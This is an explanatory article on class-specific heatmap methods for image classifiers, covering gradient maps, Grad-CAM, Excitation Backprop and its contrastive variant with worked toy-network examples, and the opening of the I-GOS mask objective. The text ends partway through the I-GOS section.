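# Class-specific heatmaps for image classifiers: Excitation Backprop, I-GOS and the evidence on what they highlight

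## Classifiers, class scores and heatmaps

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "ladybug" or "street sign". Most classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from labelled examples, so there is no written rule that a user could read to find out why the network chose "ladybug". A class-specific heatmap is a partial substitute for such a rule. It gives every pixel or region a value for how much it matters to the network's result for one chosen class, and software usually paints these values over the image on a scale from blue to red. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) defines the array behind the colours as one relevance score per pixel for the chosen class. That class need not be the correct one, and a map for a class that the network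 wrongly preferred can help to trace the mistake.

Heatmaps are also called saliency maps or attribution maps. The word "saliency" has an older use, for predictions of where people will look in a picture, and the two are easy to confuse. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, warn against judging heatmaps by where people look, since a network may classify images quite differently from a person. A heatmap is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the classifier uses, so a map that neatly covers the animal in a picture may look right to a person and still be unfaithful.

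### From pixels to class scores

Researchers designed most heatmap methods for convolutional neural networks. Such a network is a stack of layers, each of which computes a new array of numbers from the previous one. The input is the image, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the array. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, sums the products and adds a constant. On a colour image, a filter three pixels wide and three high has 27 weights (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). The layer uses the same weights at every position, so the filter responds to an edge wherever the edge lies. The results from each filter form a feature map, or channel, and a layer has many filters. Each number in a feature map is the activation of one unit,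 or neuron.

Two further operations usually follow. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes $\max(0,t)$: it passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without some such bend the whole stack would reduce to a single weighted sum. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small window, which shrinks the feature maps. Deeper layers therefore have coarser maps, and their units respond to larger patches of the image and to more complex things, such as object parts. At the end of many networks come fully connected layers, in which every unit draws on every output of the layer below. The last layer produces one number per class, the class score or logit, written $S_c$ for class $c$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

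$$P_c=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

A network with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let the inputs, standing in for pixels, be $x=(2,1,1)$. Two hidden ReLU units compute

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-x_3)=2,\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+2x_3)=3,$$

and two class scores follow from them:

$$A=3h_1-h_2=3,\qquad B=-h_1+h_2=1.$$

Softmax gives class A a probability of about 0.88 and class B about 0.12, so the verdict is A.

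A heatmap can explain a class's score or its probability, and the probability can change even when the score doesn't. If $B$ fell from 1 to 0 while $A$ stayed the same, the probability of A would rise from 0.88 to 0.95 without any new evidence for A. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred class scores when they generated images typical of a class. Their heatmaps also explain the class score. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used the softmax probability instead, so two heatmaps for the same class may explain different quantities.

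### Sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency

"How much a pixel matters" is also ambiguous. It can mean how strongly the score reacts to a small change in the pixel (sensitivity), whether removing the pixel makes the score collapse (necessity), or whether the pixel can sustain the score when everything else is removed (sufficiency).

Sensitivity is the easiest to compute, because it is the gradient: the list of rates at which the score changes with each input. In the toy network both hidden units are positive at $x=(2,1,1)$, so the ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged and the score for A simplifies to

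$$A=3(x_1+x_2-x_3)-(x_2+2x_3)=3x_1+2x_2-5x_3.$$

The gradient is $(3,2,-5)$ for A and $(-1,0,3)$ for B. A heatmap that shows only the absolute value of each entry would mark $x_3$ most strongly for class A, even though raising $x_3$ by 0.1 lowers A's score by 0.5. The map would correctly show how sensitive the score is to each input, but it would mislead anyone who took it to show the evidence for A.

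For necessity and sufficiency one has to remove inputs, and removal in turn requires a decision about what to put in their place. With zero as the replacement, the toy network gives these results:

| Inputs kept | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 3 | 1 | 8 | −2 |
| $x_1$ only | 2 | 0 | 6 | −2 |
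| $x_2$ only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_3$ only | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The input $x_1$ is necessary for class A, because removing it changes the prediction to B. Removing $x_2$ only produces a tie, but either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone is sufficient for a prediction of A. The most sensitive input, $x_3$, is neither necessary nor sufficient, and removing it raises the score for A from 3 to 8.

The table also shows a limit of gradients. Going by the gradient $(3,2,-5)$, removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together should lower the score by $3\cdot2+2\cdot1=8$, to −5. The actual score is −2, because $h_1$ stops at zero. Qi and colleagues object that in real networks, too, a gradient describes only infinitesimal changes, which in a highly nonlinear function may not resemble changes large enough to alter the prediction. Redundancy is another reason that a pixel's gradient can differ from the effect of removing it. Trędowicz,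 Struski and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Pixels Are Enough?* that a pixel may have a large gradient while the same information appears elsewhere in the image, and that a pixel with a small gradient may still be necessary for the prediction.

Fong and Vedaldi turned necessity and sufficiency into two optimisation problems. The "deletion game" is a search for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score drop sharply. The "preservation game" is a search for the smallest region that keeps the score up when the rest of the image is removed. The two regions differ in size as well as location. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, either of which would be enough for the label "dog". The preservation game can keep just one dog, but the deletion game has to remove both. Deletion seems to need the smaller region in ordinary images, though. According to *Interpretable and Fine-Grained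 Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), it generally gives the sparser result because destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives a stricter version. It defines a sufficient explanation as a minimal set of pixels that reproduces the network's original top class when a masking value replaces all the others. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose masking changes that class. Adding more of the original image to a sufficient set can change the output. In one example, a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet50 to output "ladybug", but adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the output to "eft", a young newt. The full photograph gave "ladybug" again. The same happens in the toy network, where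 $x_2$ alone gives A, $x_2$ with $x_3$ gives B, and all three inputs give A.

How much of an image "matters" depends heavily on how the term is defined. Across three networks and three datasets, Kelly and Chockler's search tool found sets of pixels sufficient for the classification that averaged about 4% of the image. Sets that were also necessary and matched the network's original confidence averaged about 53%. A heatmap that highlights a small patch and one that covers half the image can therefore both be correct for the same classification.

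### The gradient map and Grad-CAM

Two older methods are reference points for nearly all later ones. One is the plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, which shows how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. To make it, one runs the image through the network, computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every input number in a single backward pass (backpropagation, the procedure also used to train networks), and takes the largest magnitude among each pixel's three colour channels. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a high value to mean that the pixel needs to change least to affect the score most, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

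Their justification was an analogy with a linear classifier, $S_c=w\cdot x+b$, in which the size of each weight shows the importance of its pixel. Fong and Vedaldi use the same linear case against the method, because the gradient of a linear classifier is $w$ for every image, and so the "explanation" never changes. They think the nonlinearity of real networks reduces this problem without eliminating it, and they blame the problem for diffuse gradient maps, which respond strongly where the image holds nothing obviously relevant. The same thing happens in the toy network, where the gradient for A is $(3,2,-5)$ at both $x=(2,1,1)$ and $x=(5,1,1)$, and stays the same as long as both hidden units are positive. Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the result depend more on the image and keeps the sign. At $(2,1,1)$ the products are $(6,2,-5)$, so $x_1$ ranks first and $x_3$ counts as evidence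 against A.

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, moves the calculation from the pixels to a deep layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise: its units respond to class-related things such as object parts, and its feature maps still have a spatial layout, which the fully connected layers above it lose. Write $F^k$ for the $k$-th feature map of that layer and $Z$ for the number of positions in it. The method first averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get one weight per map, and then adds up the maps with those weights:

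$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c F^k\Big).$$

Suppose a layer has two feature maps of four cells each. The first has an activation of 4 in the top left cell, the second has a 4 in the bottom right, and all other cells are zero. If the weights for "cat" are 0.5 for the first map and −0.25 for the second, the weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −1 in the bottom right. The final ReLU sets the −1 to zero, so only the top left cell is highlighted. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to keep only features with a positive influence on the class. They reasoned that negative values probably belong to other classes. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class.

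Grad-CAM's heatmaps have low resolution. In VGG, a convolutional network widely used in the 2010s, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each position stands for a block 16 pixels wide, and software has to enlarge the map to overlay it on the image. Grad-CAM can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but not whether it lies in the stripes. Gradient methods that work at pixel level show such detail, though Selvaraju and colleagues complained that their maps for different classes on one image were nearly identical.

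Vision transformers are now in common use alongside convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and lets every token draw on all the others through a mechanism called attention. People often use Grad-CAM to make heatmaps for these networks. They usually discard the extra token that serves for classification, arrange the remaining tokens in the order of their patches, and treat the result as a stack of feature maps. But attention mixes information between patches, so a token deep in the network no longer represents only its own patch. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places inside a transformer block from which one could take the feature maps, each of which gives the heatmap a different mathematical meaning. They found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close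 relative to vision transformers, most of which do not fully describe how.

The choice of network can change the result greatly. When Kelly and Chockler ranked pixels by Grad-CAM and added them until the network returned its original classification, ResNet50 needed about 2,600 pixels on average and Swin, a transformer, needed about 30,500. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 heatmap methods on eight networks and concluded that rankings of methods established on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. Methods built for transformers now exist, such as *DAVE* (2026), but most of the classic comparisons between heatmap methods used convolutional networks, so their results are mainly evidence about those networks.

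### Backward signals and mask searches

Excitation Backprop and I-GOS represent two families of methods that go beyond the plain gradient. Excitation Backprop, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, sends a signal for the chosen class down through the network, as the gradient map does, but uses a different rule to divide it among the units at each layer. This backward pass is quick and doesn't alter the image, so the map is only as meaningful as the rule. Fong and Vedaldi regarded such rules, including Excitation Backprop's, as heuristics that give pleasing pictures of unclear meaning, whereas Zhang and colleagues interpret theirs exactly in terms of probabilities. I-GOS, the method of Qi and colleagues, searches for a small set of pixels whose removal lowers the class score. The search takes many passes through the network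 for every image, but anyone can check the result by removing the pixels and measuring the new score, although this check depends on how the network handles an image with a piece missing.

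## Excitation Backprop: sending a class signal down through the network

### From winner-take-all to winning probabilities

Excitation Backprop grew out of Selective Tuning, a theory of human and primate vision. *Modeling visual attention via selective tuning* (1995) treats vision as a search problem and attention as what makes the search efficient. In this theory, the visual system is a pyramid of layers. Signals spread upwards from the image, and each unit responds to one patch of it, called the unit's receptive field. Receptive fields are larger in higher layers. A strong response at the top shows that something is present but not where it is. In *Attending to visual motion* (2005), Tsotsos, Liu and colleagues argue that an upward pass alone cannot recover the location. Receptive fields in the brain overlap, so one stimulus excites many units in each higher layer and the signal blurs.

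Selective Tuning therefore adds a downward pass of winner-take-all competitions, each of which finds the largest response in a set of units. The first competition covers the whole top layer. Its winner triggers a competition among the units that feed directly into it, and this repeats down to the image. The model switches off connections that did not contribute to a winner, until the top unit responds as it would if the attended object stood on a blank background. A competition can have several winners. *Attentional Modulation and Selection* (Rothenstein and Tsotsos, 2014) describes a version in which every response within a margin θ of the largest one wins. If the responses are 9, 8.5 and 6 and the margin is 1, the first two win.

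An image classifier is a similar pyramid with class scores at the top. Zhang and colleagues kept the layer-by-layer descent but changed the competition. A deterministic competition yields a binary map, in which each unit has either won or lost. They wanted graded maps that would show subtle differences between classes, so they made the competition at each layer probabilistic, with strong contributors more likely to win. A unit's value in the heatmap is its probability of winning. Software computes this probability directly, without sampling winners, and leaves the activations from the forward pass unchanged.

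Biparva and Tsotsos (2017) applied the deterministic idea to convolutional networks in *STNet*. At each unit, their method drops the weaker contributions, keeps one group of the stronger ones (in a convolutional layer, a connected patch) and shares the signal only among that group. They compared it with Excitation Backprop on GoogleNet, a convolutional network of the mid-2010s, by drawing boxes around the main objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The error rates were 38.6% for their method and 38.7% for Excitation Backprop, so the graded probabilities gave no advantage in finding one dominant object. The probabilities do help when one map has to be subtracted from another, as in the contrastive version below.

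### The rule for one step down

The method assumes that activations are never negative, which holds for any layer that ends in a ReLU. It also assumes that each unit detects some visual feature and that its activation rises with the confidence of the detection. This second assumption is an empirical generalisation, and Zhang and colleagues support it by citing studies that found detectors for edges and colours in low layers and for objects and body parts in high ones.

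Because the signal travels from the class to the image, the words "parent" and "child" run from top to bottom. A unit's parents are the units above that draw on it, and its children are the units below that feed it. Suppose that unit $a_i$ has won. Write $\hat a_j$ for the activation of a child $a_j$ and $w_{ji}$ for the weight of the connection between them. The conditional winning probability, the chance that this child wins next, is

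$$P(a_j\mid a_i)=\begin{cases}Z_i\,\hat a_j\,w_{ji} & \text{if } w_{ji}\ge 0,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad Z_i=\frac{1}{\sum_{k:\,w_{ki}\ge 0}\hat a_k\,w_{ki}}.$$

The product $\hat a_j w_{ji}$ is the amount that the child adds to its parent's sum, and $Z_i$ rescales these amounts into shares that add up to one. The method is named after connections with non-negative weights, which are called "excitatory". A child with a negative, or "inhibitory", weight can only lower the parent's activation, so it gets no share.

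Most units have several parents. The marginal winning probability of a unit adds up what arrives from all of them, each weighted by that parent's own probability of winning:

$$P(a_j)=\sum_{a_i\in\mathcal P_j}P(a_j\mid a_i)\,P(a_i),$$

where $\mathcal P_j$ is the set of parents of $a_j$. Starting with a probability of one on the chosen class, one can work downwards from layer to layer.

The toy network of the previous section shows the rule at work. Its inputs were $x=(2,1,1)$, its hidden units $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-x_3)=2$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+2x_3)=3$, and its class scores $A=3h_1-h_2=3$ and $B=-h_1+h_2=1$. Class A has one excitatory child, $h_1$, which gets the whole signal even though $h_2$ is more active. The excitatory children of $h_1$ are $x_1$, which contributes 2, and $x_2$, which contributes 1. They receive two thirds and one third, and the MWP map for A is

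$$\left(\tfrac23,\ \tfrac13,\ 0\right).$$

A strict winner-take-all rule would have given $(1,0,0)$. For class B the signal goes to $h_2$ and from there to $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the map is $(0,\frac13,\frac23)$.

Both maps add up to one, although A's score is three times B's, because an MWP map divides a fixed amount of credit regardless of how much evidence there was. Even a class with a very low score gets a map that totals one, provided that active excitatory paths lead down from it, so the map's brightness does not indicate the class score. The total falls short only where a unit has no active excitatory children, since $Z_i$ is then defined as zero and the signal stops. This can happen even at an active unit, if only a positive constant, or bias, keeps it active.

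### The algorithm for a layer

For a convolutional or fully connected layer, the calculation takes five steps. Let $\mathbf a$ be the activations at the bottom of the layer, $\mathbf p$ the probabilities arriving at its top, and $W$ the weights, with one row per lower unit and one column per upper unit. The right-hand column shows how the signal for class A passes from the hidden units of the toy network to its inputs, where $\mathbf a=(2,1,1)$ and $\mathbf p=(1,0)$.

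| Step | Operation | Toy network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set negative weights to zero: $W^+=\max(W,0)$ | $h_1$: (1, 1, 0); $h_2$: (0, 1, 2) |
| 2 | Run the layer forwards: $\mathbf s=W^{+\top}\mathbf a$ | (3, 3) |
| 3 | Divide the arriving signal, entry by entry: $\mathbf q=\mathbf p\oslash\mathbf s$ | (1/3, 0) |
| 4 | Send the result backwards: $\mathbf r=W^+\mathbf q$ | (1/3, 1/3, 0) |
| 5 | Multiply by the activations, entry by entry: $\mathbf p'=\mathbf a\odot\mathbf r$ | (2/3, 1/3, 0) |

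In step 2, $h_1$ gets the value 3 instead of its real activation, 2, because step 1 removed the contribution of $x_3$. The algorithm therefore can't reuse the sums from the original forward pass. Steps 2 and 4 take most of the time, and each takes about as long as an ordinary forward or backward operation. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate that the whole procedure takes about twice as long as standard backpropagation through the same layers.

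ReLU and max pooling pass the signal down exactly as in ordinary backpropagation. Each ReLU output has one child, its input, which receives the whole signal. An output with zero activation never has a signal to pass on, because $\hat a_j=0$ makes its winning probability zero. Each max-pooling output also has one child, the largest value in its window, which receives the whole signal. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal positive weights, so the five steps apply to it.

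Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.excitation_backprop* adapts the rule to ResNets, which also use batch normalisation and skip connections. Batch normalisation rescales and shifts each channel, and the code copies the signal through it unchanged. A skip connection adds an earlier layer's output to a later layer's, and the code splits the signal in proportion to the two values. Either step can break the logic of the method. If a channel's learned scale is negative, a positive weight in the preceding convolution lowers the channel's final value, yet the rule still treats the weight as excitatory. At a skip connection, the values can be negative because the ReLU comes after the addition. If the branches contribute −1 and 3, their sum is 2 and the shares are −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to one but are not probabilities.

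Activation functions with negative values, such as tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, also violate the first assumption. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing $\hat a_j$ in the rule by $\hat a_j+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the minimum of the function's range. The correction fails as printed. If two children have equal weights and activations of 0.5 and −0.5, adding the minimum, −1, gives −0.5 and −1.5. Dividing by their sum gives shares of 0.25 and 0.75, so the less active child receives more. The formula works if $\lambda$ is the absolute value of the minimum, here 1, which gives shifted activations of 1.5 and 0.5 and shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The error has no effect for the sigmoid function, whose values start at zero. Even with the correct sign, the shift gives a share to a unit with zero activation, which fits poorly with the idea that activation measures detection.

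### The map as a random walk

The probabilities also describe a random walk. A walker starts at the chosen class, steps to one of its children with the conditional winning probability, steps from there to one of that unit's children, and stops on reaching the lowest layer. In mathematical terms this is an absorbing Markov chain: the next step depends only on where the walker is now, and every walk ends in a state that it cannot leave. Zhang and colleagues write the step probabilities as a matrix with four blocks,

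$$P=\begin{bmatrix}Q & R\\ \mathbf 0 & I\end{bmatrix},\qquad N=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}Q^k=(I-Q)^{-1}.$$

Here $Q$ holds the transition probabilities between units above the lowest layer, $R$ holds those for steps into that layer, and $I$ is an identity matrix, which keeps the walker in place once it reaches that layer. Each entry of $N$, the chain's fundamental matrix, is the expected number of visits to one unit from a given starting point. The signal in a feedforward network only moves down, so a walker visits each unit at most once, and the expected number of visits equals the probability of a visit.

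In the toy network, $Q$ has two non-zero entries, the steps from A to $h_1$ and from B to $h_2$, both with probability 1. No walk takes two such steps in a row, so $Q^2=0$ and $N=I+Q$. The rows of $R$ for the hidden units are $(\frac23,\frac13,0)$ and $(0,\frac13,\frac23)$, and the product $NR$ reproduces the two MWP maps. These matrices would be enormous for a real network, but the layer-by-layer calculation gives the same answer without building them.

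Treating the method as a random walk lets us prove that the map is linear in the class signal, because the map at the lowest layer is $P_0NR$, where $P_0$ is the row of starting probabilities. For example, a walker that starts at A or B with equal probability produces the average of their two maps, $(\frac13,\frac13,\frac13)$. More generally, a single pass with any weighted combination of class signals gives the same combination of their maps. The map isn't linear in the image, however, because the step probabilities depend on the activations.

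Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another family of heatmap methods, redistributes the class score down through the network according to each unit's contributions. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) identifies Excitation Backprop with one LRP variant, the $z^+$ rule, which uses only positive contributions. A third approach, Deep Taylor decomposition, also justifies this rule. Excitation Backprop and the $z^+$ rule differ only in how they treat biases. In LRP, as that paper defines it, a positive bias absorbs a share of the signal, whereas Excitation Backprop leaves biases out when dividing the signal.

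### Where to stop

To make a heatmap, Zhang and colleagues stop the walk at an intermediate layer and add up the probabilities of all channels at each position, which gives a grid of numbers that sum to one. They never continue the walk to the pixels, because the usual preparation of an image subtracts an average value and leaves some inputs negative.

Maps become finer the further down the signal travels, as VGG16's maps for "tabby cat" show. Zhang and colleagues chose the stopping layer for each network by its performance on images set aside for this choice. They used the fifth convolutional layer in CNN-S (an improved version of the early AlexNet network), the fourth pooling layer in VGG16 and the second pooling layer in GoogleNet. The theory doesn't determine which layer to use, so anyone who applies the method to a new network has to choose one, and maps from different layers are not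 directly comparable.

The choice of layer mattered little, at least on GoogleNet. The accuracy of the contrastive maps was similar at two pooling layers, with 56 and 14 positions along the shorter side of the image, and fell slightly at the last convolutional block, with only 7. Plain gradients gave no meaningful map at that last block. Zhang and colleagues explain that the gradient there does not depend on the block's activations. If a network averages each channel over all positions and then applies one linear layer, the gradient for a class is the same at every position, so it cannot show where anything is. Excitation Backprop multiplies by the activations, which differ between positions.

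The starting signal can also carry spatial information. For non-square images, Zhang and colleagues slid each classifier across the image to get a class score at many positions. They used this grid of scores as the starting signal, so that more of the walks begin where the classifier responds strongly to the class.

### The contrastive map

MWP maps for different classes on the same image can look much alike. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, GoogleNet's map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. The rule makes such overlap likely because a class passes its signal to every active unit it connects to positively, and many of these units detect features that large animals share. In the toy network, $x_2$ receives one third of A's signal and one third of B's.

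To remove what is shared, Zhang and colleagues invent a unit for "not A", whose incoming weights are those of A with the signs reversed. They compute its MWP map by the same rule and subtract it from the map for A. This is the contrastive MWP, or c-MWP, map. In the toy network A has weights of 3 on $h_1$ and −1 on $h_2$, so "not A" has weights of −3 and 1. Its only excitatory child is $h_2$, and its map is $(0,\frac13,\frac23)$. The subtraction gives

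$$\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac13,0\right)-\left(0,\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right)=\left(\tfrac23,\,0,\,-\tfrac23\right).$$

The shared input $x_2$ has cancelled. The last step sets negative values to zero and leaves $(\frac23,0,0)$.

"Not A" has the same map as B here only because the toy network has two classes whose weights have opposite signs. In general, "not A" depends only on A's weights and consists of the features with negative weights for A, whichever classes those features belong to.

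Computing two complete maps would take two passes, but only the top layer differs between them. Let $P_1$ be the step probabilities from the classes to the layer below and $\bar P_1$ the corresponding probabilities with reversed weights, and let $P_2,\dots,P_{n-1}$ be those of the layers further down. Then

$$P_0P_1P_2\cdots P_{n-1}-P_0\bar P_1P_2\cdots P_{n-1}=P_0\,(P_1-\bar P_1)\,P_2\cdots P_{n-1}.$$

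We therefore only need to apply the rule twice to the top layer, subtract, and send the difference down once. In the toy network, the difference at the hidden layer is $(1,0)-(0,1)=(1,-1)$. The 1 on $h_1$ sends $(\frac23,\frac13,0)$ to the inputs and the −1 on $h_2$ sends $(0,-\frac13,-\frac23)$, so the contributions to $x_2$ cancel.

The two signals don't cancel at the top layer, because each weight there is excitatory either for A or for "not A". They can cancel only at a unit further down that both reach. The negative values must therefore stay in place until the end. Setting them to zero at the hidden layer would make the final map the ordinary $(\frac23,\frac13,0)$. Unless the two maps are identical, some positive values always remain after the negative ones are set to zero at the end, because each map adds up to one and their difference therefore adds up to zero.

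Because of linearity, the subtraction can also happen at different layers. Facebook's code runs the image through the network twice, once with the last layer's weights reversed, and subtracts at a layer the user picks. The extra pass slows the calculation but, in exact arithmetic, doesn't change the map.

### Why the normalisation matters

The subtraction makes sense only if the two maps are on the same scale, which the factor $Z_i$ ensures. Without it, the contrastive signal in the toy network would be 6 on $h_1$ (activation 2 times weight 3) and −3 on $h_2$. Passing these values down in the same way gives $(12,3,-6)$ at the inputs. The shared input $x_2$ no longer cancels, because A's positive weight is larger in magnitude than its negative one.

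Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on GoogleNet with the pointing game, which counts a hit when the heatmap's highest point lies on an object of the chosen class. They used difficult images from the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection, in which objects of that class cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. Their full method scored 72.3%. A version without $Z_i$ scored 41.6%, slightly less than the 42.6% from always pointing at the centre of the image. A third version computed the maps for the class and its opposite separately and scaled each to a total of one before subtracting. It scored 58.1%, below the 60.4% of the plain MWP map without contrast.

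The third version shows that a common total is not enough. It would give the right answer in the toy network, because each signal there passes through a single hidden unit. In a deep network, a signal spreads over thousands of units, and without a division at each unit, those with large weights and activations take a growing share of the signal at each layer. The 2016 test covered only one network and one set of images, but the gaps are large.

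Zhang and colleagues also tried the contrast on three other methods. It is useless for the gradient map, because reversing the weights changes the gradient's signs but not its magnitudes, so the subtraction leaves zero everywhere. For class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, the map for "not A" is the map for A with its signs reversed. Subtracting it doubles every value, so the highest point doesn't move and the score stays at 61.9%. For the deconvolution method, which discards negative signals at every ReLU on the way down, the contrast raised the score from 49.4% to 67.7%. Methods that treat positive and negative weights alike already include the negative weights in their maps, so the contrast adds nothing. Deconvolution and Excitation Backprop discard negative signals, and the "not A" unit restores those from the top layer.

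Normalisation also has the drawback of giving "not A" exactly as much signal as A, however weak the evidence against A is. The toy network's contrastive map would be the same if A's weight on $h_2$ were −0.01 instead of −1.

Other contrastive methods compare the chosen class directly with other classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) tests three, which subtract from the chosen class's gradient either the gradients of all other classes, the gradient of the strongest other class, or a weighted sum of the other classes' gradients. In the toy network, subtracting B's gradient from A's gives $(3,2,-5)-(-1,0,3)=(4,2,-8)$. Such a map shows what favors A over B, which the c-MWP map shows only indirectly, through whatever A's own weights count against A.

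### What the maps should cover

If the rule works as its derivation suggests, an MWP map should cover most of an object, because it credits all active features that support the class, including those that also support other classes. A c-MWP map should cover only the object's most distinctive part. Zhang and colleagues observed this difference. Their contrastive maps were better at picking out one object among several but much worse at outlining a whole object. *Visualizing and Quantifying Discriminative Features for Face Recognition* draws the same distinction for photographs of celebrities. The plain map shows the features that lead the network to identify a person, while the contrastive map shows what distinguishes that person from the others in the training data.

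Either map may fall outside the object, since a classifier may use evidence from elsewhere in the image. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict some 18,000 tags for stock photographs. In a picture of a family, the map for "couple" lay on the two adults, but the map for "father" lay mostly on the child. Sinks and taps often appear together, and in one image the map for one of them fell on the other. They list this as a failure, and it is one for locating objects, but the map may well be correct about what the network uses.

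Videos show the difference between the two maps most clearly. In *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017) extended the method to recurrent networks, which process a video frame by frame and carry information forward in time. They replaced the network's tanh functions with ReLUs, which they found to perform about equally well, and scaled the signal to sum to one across all frames and positions. For the action "surfing", the plain map highlighted the surfer and the contrastive map highlighted the waves. For "basketball dunk", they highlighted the player and the hoop, respectively. People appear in nearly every action video, so the person does little to distinguish one action from another. The contrastive map was therefore far less accurate than the plain map at pointing to the person (39.1% against 61.5%), but it was better at finding when in the video an action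 took place.

A contrastive map can also omit real evidence. In the toy network, $x_2$ is zero in the c-MWP map for A, although the removal table in the previous section showed that $x_2$ alone is enough to predict A. The plain map has the opposite fault, giving $x_2$ a third of the credit for class B even though B's score at this point simplifies to $-x_1+3x_3$, so small changes to $x_2$ do not affect it.

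### Evidence against the class

Neither kind of map reflects inhibition below the top layer. The input $x_3$ lowers $h_1$ and thus A's score. If the weight of that connection were 0 instead of −1, $h_1$ would rise from 2 to 3 and A's score would double from 3 to 6, but the MWP and c-MWP maps would not change. The −⅔ that $x_3$ had in the contrastive map before the final cut came entirely through $h_2$, to which it has a positive connection. The rule also leaves out double negatives. Because $h_1$ lowers B's score, $x_3$ supports B by lowering $h_1$, just as a positive connection would.

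LRP has a more general rule that keeps both signs. It splits the value $R_j$ of an upper unit into a part for its positive contributions, weighted by $\alpha$, and a part for its negative ones, weighted by $\beta$. Leaving out biases, and with $[u]^+=\max(u,0)$ and $[u]^-=\max(-u,0)$, the value of a lower unit is

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{[\hat a_iw_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k[\hat a_kw_{kj}]^+}-\beta\,\frac{[\hat a_iw_{ij}]^-}{\sum_k[\hat a_kw_{kj}]^-}\right)R_j.$$

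With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, this is Excitation Backprop. With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and A's score of 3 as the starting value, the toy network's hidden units get 6 and −3, and its inputs get $(8,2,-10)$. Now $x_3$ appears as strong evidence against A, which fits the fact that removing it raises A's score. The input values should add up to the score of 3, but they add up to 0 because $h_2$ has no negative contributions to receive its $\beta$ share.

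*Playing the Network Backward* also turns this rule into a random walk, by adding a second player. Whenever the walk crosses a negative weight, the turn passes to the other player. The map is the difference between the weighted visits on the two players' turns. A second negative weight returns the turn to the first player, so a double negative counts as support.

The same paper adds a "temperature" that sets how strongly the walk favours the largest contributions. At a temperature of 1, the shares are proportional to the contributions, as in Excitation Backprop. At 0.5, they are proportional to the squares of the contributions, so the shares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ under $h_1$ change from 2:1 to 4:1. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of the largest contributor approaches 1, which gives the deterministic winner-take-all competition that Zhang and colleagues had set out to soften. In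 tests on a vision transformer, low-temperature settings produced the maps that best matched object outlines, but these maps were less robust to small image changes and did worse on faithfulness tests than the best LRP variants.

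## I-GOS: searching for the pixels whose removal lowers the class score

Qi and colleagues took the objective of I-GOS (Integrated-Gradients Optimized Saliency) from Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game, which searches for the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the class score. They changed the direction in which the search moves.

### The mask objective

A mask $M$ gives each pixel $u$ a number $m_u$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the pixel keeps its original value, at 0 it takes the value of the same pixel in a baseline image, and values in between mix the two. If $x$ is the image, $\tilde x$ the baseline and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry, the masked image is

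$$\Phi(M)=M\odot x+(1-M)\odot\tilde x,$$

and the search looks for the mask that minimises

$$F(M)=S_c(\Phi(M))+\lambda_1\sum_u(1-m_u)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M).$$

The first term is the class score of the masked image. The second penalizes the area removed, since otherwise the search could replace the whole picture. The third, total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring mask values. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the area and roughness penalties count relative to a drop in the score.

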